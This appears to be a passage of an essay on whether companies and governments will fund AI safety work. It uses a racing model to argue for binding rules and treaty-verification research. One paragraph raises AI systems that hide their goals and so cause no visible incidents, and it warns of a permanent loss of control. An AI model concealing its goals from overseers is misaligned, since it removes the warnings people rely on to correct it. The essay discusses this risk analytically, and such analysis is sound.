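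This result holds only if the company's gains from greater capabilities have no limit. Airlines, for example, gain very little from flying recklessly, so most improvements in aircraft safety have made passengers safer. In Gan's model, the offset is also only partial. Making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the companies kept the same pace, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. Across the cases Gan examined with more productive safety research, the faster race cancelled between 26% and 34% of the gain.

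### Whether governments will step in

Governments could also take over some of the work. In the commercial argument, they are compared to a thermostat. Visible incidents worry officials, so they require more safety work. Incidents then become rarer and the officials relax. According to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, Ted Lieu presented his shutdown bill as an answer to the Hugging Face hack, which fits the comparison. If rogue AI was neglected because it seemed speculative, that neglect should shrink as the danger becomes easier to see.

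Effort to reduce a risk responds to the problems people can see, but a system that hides its goals causes no visible incidents. The amount of effort could therefore settle at a level that looks adequate but isn't. Governments that wait for a clear warning may also get one too late, since nobody can reverse a permanent loss of control.

So far, voluntary action has covered only some kinds of work. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Gan describes. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent auditor and set up a board committee to oversee the results. If the companies keep these promises, they will pay for a lot of testing and auditing that donors might otherwise have funded. The accord sets no penalties and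 no limit on how fast the companies develop AI.

### Work that companies have no motive to do

A student who wants to do work that others wouldn't do anyway should look for useful work that companies wouldn't profit from doing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are delayed, widely spread or hard to trace back to them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that there is probably also too little exploratory research, because it costs money upfront and its results help competitors as much as the company that paid for it.

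Rules that bind every company are the clearest case, because no company can supply them alone. In Gan's model, if one of the three companies slows to the pace best for all three, its rivals slow only partly and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three have to slow down, it falls to 6%. Making every company devote five times as much of its computing power to safety, with no limit on speed, lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 54%. The gap arises because a common rule removes the fear of losing the race, which extra safety research leaves in place. That reason applies beyond Gan's model, though the figures depend on its assumptions.

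The writer who makes the commercial argument therefore recommends funding political advocacy and research on how countries could verify that others were keeping to a treaty. Companies can respond to advocacy too, by hiring more lobbyists. The writer replies that this at least costs the companies money, that each extra dollar they spend on lobbying probably achieves less, and that the public doesn't trust them. That seems reasonable, but the result of a campaign still depends on how its opponents react, and you can't learn that by counting campaigners.

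A company is also unlikely to replace a student who does ambitious research with no commercial use yet, such as the mathematical theory of agents. The two halves of the premise conflict here. When fewer people want to do a piece of work, a student is less likely to be replaced but has more reason to ask whether the others know something. How strong that reason is depends on who has turned the work down. Companies would ignore a treaty-verification project however valuable it was, so their lack of interest is almost no evidence about u. A philanthropic funder that shares the student's values, has money to spare and has studied the project carefully is much closer to the bottom row of the table, and if it says no, the student should find out why.
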